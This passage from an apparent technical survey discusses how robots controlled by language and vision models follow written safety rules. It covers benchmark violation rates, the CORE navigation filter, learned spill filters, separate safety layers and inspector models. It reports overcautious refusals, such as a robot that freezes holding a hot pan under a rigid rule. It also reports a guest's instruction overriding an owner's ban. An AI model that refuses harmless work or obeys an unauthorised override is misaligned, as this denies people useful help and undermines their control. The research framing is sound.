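A robot may also fail to follow a written rule. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models physical limits in English. In one instruction, the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm, needed both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and could not lift anything heavier. The model then had to point to the objects in an image that met the limits. It broke the rule if any point landed on a forbidden object.

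Across 164 pairs of rules and images, models available in September 2025 broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many of these rules are the kind that were easy to enforce in the section on torque and force. A robot with a force sensor can start to lift a box and measure the load, but these models had to guess the weight from a picture. They erred most often on rules about the gripper, such as not picking up an object that would swing out of a simple clamp. A designer who has a numeric limit and a sensor should therefore keep using them, and use English only for hazards that no sensor measures directly.

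The models could identify danger in text much better than these results suggest. From a short description of a scene, the three leading models picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the top score was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. A robot may therefore miss a pill in a toddler's hand even if its model can identify the poisoning risk from a written description.

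Training on only 200 examples greatly improved a model by teaching it to list every object in the image, mark whether each one met the rule, and only then answer. After further reinforcement learning that penalised violations, it broke fewer rules than any leading model. Google's later *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions, so the 2025 rates probably overstate how often a current model would fail. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced a new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which includes tests of how a robot's model resolves uncertainty.

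### From a camera image to a speed limit

In these tests, the models only answered questions. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE that also controls a moving robot. CORE starts with general guidance, such as to follow pedestrian social norms, and has no map and no list of hazards. It works in four steps:

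1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, examines the camera image and writes rules with a short justification. Each rule combines a type of object with one of four relations: ON, NEAR, AROUND or BETWEEN. For example, it can mark ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe.
2. A second model outlines these objects in the image. For AROUND, the program widens the outline, and for BETWEEN it fills the gap between objects, such as traffic cones.
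3. Using measurements from a depth camera, the program transfers the safe and unsafe areas to a floor map made of 20 cm squares. It counts how often each square has looked safe. A square that looked safe in four observations out of ten gets an estimate of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot must stay out of it.
4. A filter changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible while keeping it inside the permitted area.

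The filter is a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. If h is the distance to the boundary in metres, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −0.25h

A robot 2 m from a line of cones may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s, and a robot 0.4 m away at up to 0.1 m/s. If a robot always approaches at the highest permitted speed, its distance from the cones shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.25t), where t is the time in seconds, and never reaches zero. The Franka arm's speed limit near the end of a joint's range serves the same purpose.

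Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's goal would have led it somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones, and the filter had to prevent this. In the other half the route was safe, and the filter had to let the robot through.

| Source of the rules | Safe tasks handled correctly | Unsafe tasks handled correctly |
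|---|---|---|
| People who knew the hazards, in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model that had not seen the place | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| None, only obstacle avoidance | 100% | 0% |

The language model in the third row received the same explanation of how to write rules as CORE's model, but it had to write them before the robot set off. It produced generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs, and missed most of the dangers. Rules written in advance work very well when their author knows the building (top row), and CORE does almost as well without that knowledge.

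CORE failed three times in simulation. In two of those trials, the vision-language model detected the hazard too late. In the third, errors in the depth measurements produced a false obstacle. With a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. One of the four failures came from an overly strict rule, and the others from misidentifying an object or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

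None of the failures came from the filter. As with the controllers that Bayat and colleagues built from temporal logic, the robot reliably obeyed its rules, but getting the right rules was difficult. The success rates also cover only six different unsafe tasks in simulation and three in the laboratory, each repeated five times.

The vision-language model is also slow. It takes 4.1 seconds to process an image, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 2 m. On a separate set of 100 images, the model predicted the safe areas correctly 91% of the time and the unsafe ones 85% of the time. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but got only 67% of the unsafe areas right. Leaving out the written justification also saved time, but accuracy on safe areas fell to 61%.

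Ravichandran and colleagues calculate a guarantee that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will stay safe. The guarantee assumes that the model detects hazards about as well in new places as it did in their tests, and that it recognises a dangerous area before the robot enters it.

CORE's rules only cover where the robot may go. Its four relations can keep the robot away from a shelf of plates, but they can't express a rule against serving peanuts or a requirement that a plate stay whole.

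### Learned filters for spills

Some hazards are easier to recognise than to describe. To define a spill mathematically, a designer might have to track the liquid as it moves, but anyone can see a spill in a photograph. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that learns to recognise such hazards. A classifier learns which scenes count as failures, and a world model, a neural network trained on recordings, predicts how a scene will change after each action. The filter uses both to estimate when failure will soon become unavoidable, and overrides the robot's action before that point.

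A learned filter calculates the backward reachable tube from the previous section using images instead of positions and speeds. It can take account of how a bag or a cup will move, which CORE's rules do not, but someone has to include spills among the failures it learns from. CORE's model can recognise a wet floor sign without that preparation, because it learned about such signs from general text and images.

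Robots need to predict physical consequences because stopping, the usual safe response, can itself cause a spill. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the arm's controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin slightly earlier, so the robot must know in advance whether its container is full.

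### The case for a separate safety layer

If a robot's common sense is part of the model that controls it, no separate check can stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore want a safety layer outside the model that every plan and command must pass through. One part of the layer would reject plans that make no sense, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Another would block or adjust motor commands that break physical limits. The robot needs both parts because a force limit does not distinguish toys from pans, and a language model may be too slow to prevent a collision. Engineers could test and update each part without retraining the robot's main model.

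*LEASH* (2026) reports that recent frameworks for controlling robots with general-purpose models check for nothing beyond workspace limits, step sizes and collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but warns that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

Results from software agents support using separate checks for rules that a program can test. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without such checks broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Adding the checks prevented all of these violations and left the agents at least as useful.

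Explicit rules also make it clear who decides what is acceptable. Ye and colleagues have experts write the rules because they think the responsible institution must make those decisions. Tsai and colleagues apply a similar argument to a home. If the owner bans the robot from a room and a guest then asks it to fetch something from there, both instructions reach the model as ordinary English, and it may treat the guest's request as replacing the ban. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the model its safety rules through a separate input, with an outside check on who may change them.

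A robot with a long list of rules still has to select the ones that apply, and even a perfectly worded rule isn't enforced if it isn't selected. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space*, collected 93 written rules and trained a small model to select the relevant ones for each task. In new scenes, it found only 37.5% of the rules that applied, and about 60% of those it selected were irrelevant. Selecting rules by how closely their wording matched the task found only 24.3% of those that applied.

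Wu and colleagues therefore added an inspector, a vision-language model that reviews each plan before the robot carries it out. The best version judged 97.7% of 390 test cases correctly and supplied about 98% of the missing rules. The complete system was much less reliable when it had to learn as it went along. After 40 scenes, human reviewers accepted its plans as safe and complete in only 5 of the next 10.

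The inspector relies on the same sort of common sense as the planner it checks, so part of the original problem remains. Kim, Chen and colleagues concede that two such models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe in 10% of risky situations, and an inspector misses 10% of unsafe plans. If the mistakes are independent, 1% of risky situations end in an unsafe action. If half of the planner's mistakes involve hazards that the inspector can't recognise either, more than 5% do.

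Sinha and colleagues add that a mismatch between two layers, in timing or in how they represent the scene, can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. They want designers to work on safety throughout, including in the training data and the hardware, since software checks cannot detect spoiled milk if the robot has no smell sensor.

A separate layer is clearly worth having for force and speed, where it can use its own sensors and a fixed limit. It is also useful as a second check for semantic hazards, but it is much less independent there.

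### Missed hazards, needless refusals and changing contexts

A robot with common sense about objects may still fail to notice how they are connected. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot recognises both objects and keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The robot might even have a rule against breaking glass, but it doesn't know that moving the lamp will move the pitcher. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the robot look from another angle or ask the user when it can't see where the cord goes.

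A model can also block something harmless, as CORE did when an overly strict rule stopped the robot from taking a safe route. In a home, refusing to act may itself be dangerous. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. Under a simple rule against hot objects near children, the robot would reject the plan and stand there holding the pan. In their solution, the robot slows down, keeps 1 m from the child instead of 0.3 m, and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If it can't keep that distance, it rejects the plan or asks a person.

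The right reading of a rule can also change with the context. A wet floor sign in a corridor means that the robot should keep clear, but one folded up in a cupboard doesn't, and a robot sent to fetch it has to approach it. "Stop if someone steps in front of you" is good advice for a robot carrying an empty container, but if the container is full of water, an abrupt stop can splash the person.

Sometimes the relevant context is no longer visible. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. If someone later asks the robot to wipe a pale chair, the folded cloth may look clean. A rule against using dirty cloths won't help if the robot's record lists the cloth as washed, so they argue that the restriction should stay in force until the robot has checked the cloth itself.

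These failures are harder to audit than a force limit. CORE writes new rules every few seconds, so nobody can review them all before the robot starts work. An engineer can test its judgement on sample scenes, but the next house will contain different ones. If someone has kept CORE's written justifications, they could help an accident investigator see which rules the model wrote at the time, although the reasons it gave may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's explanation.
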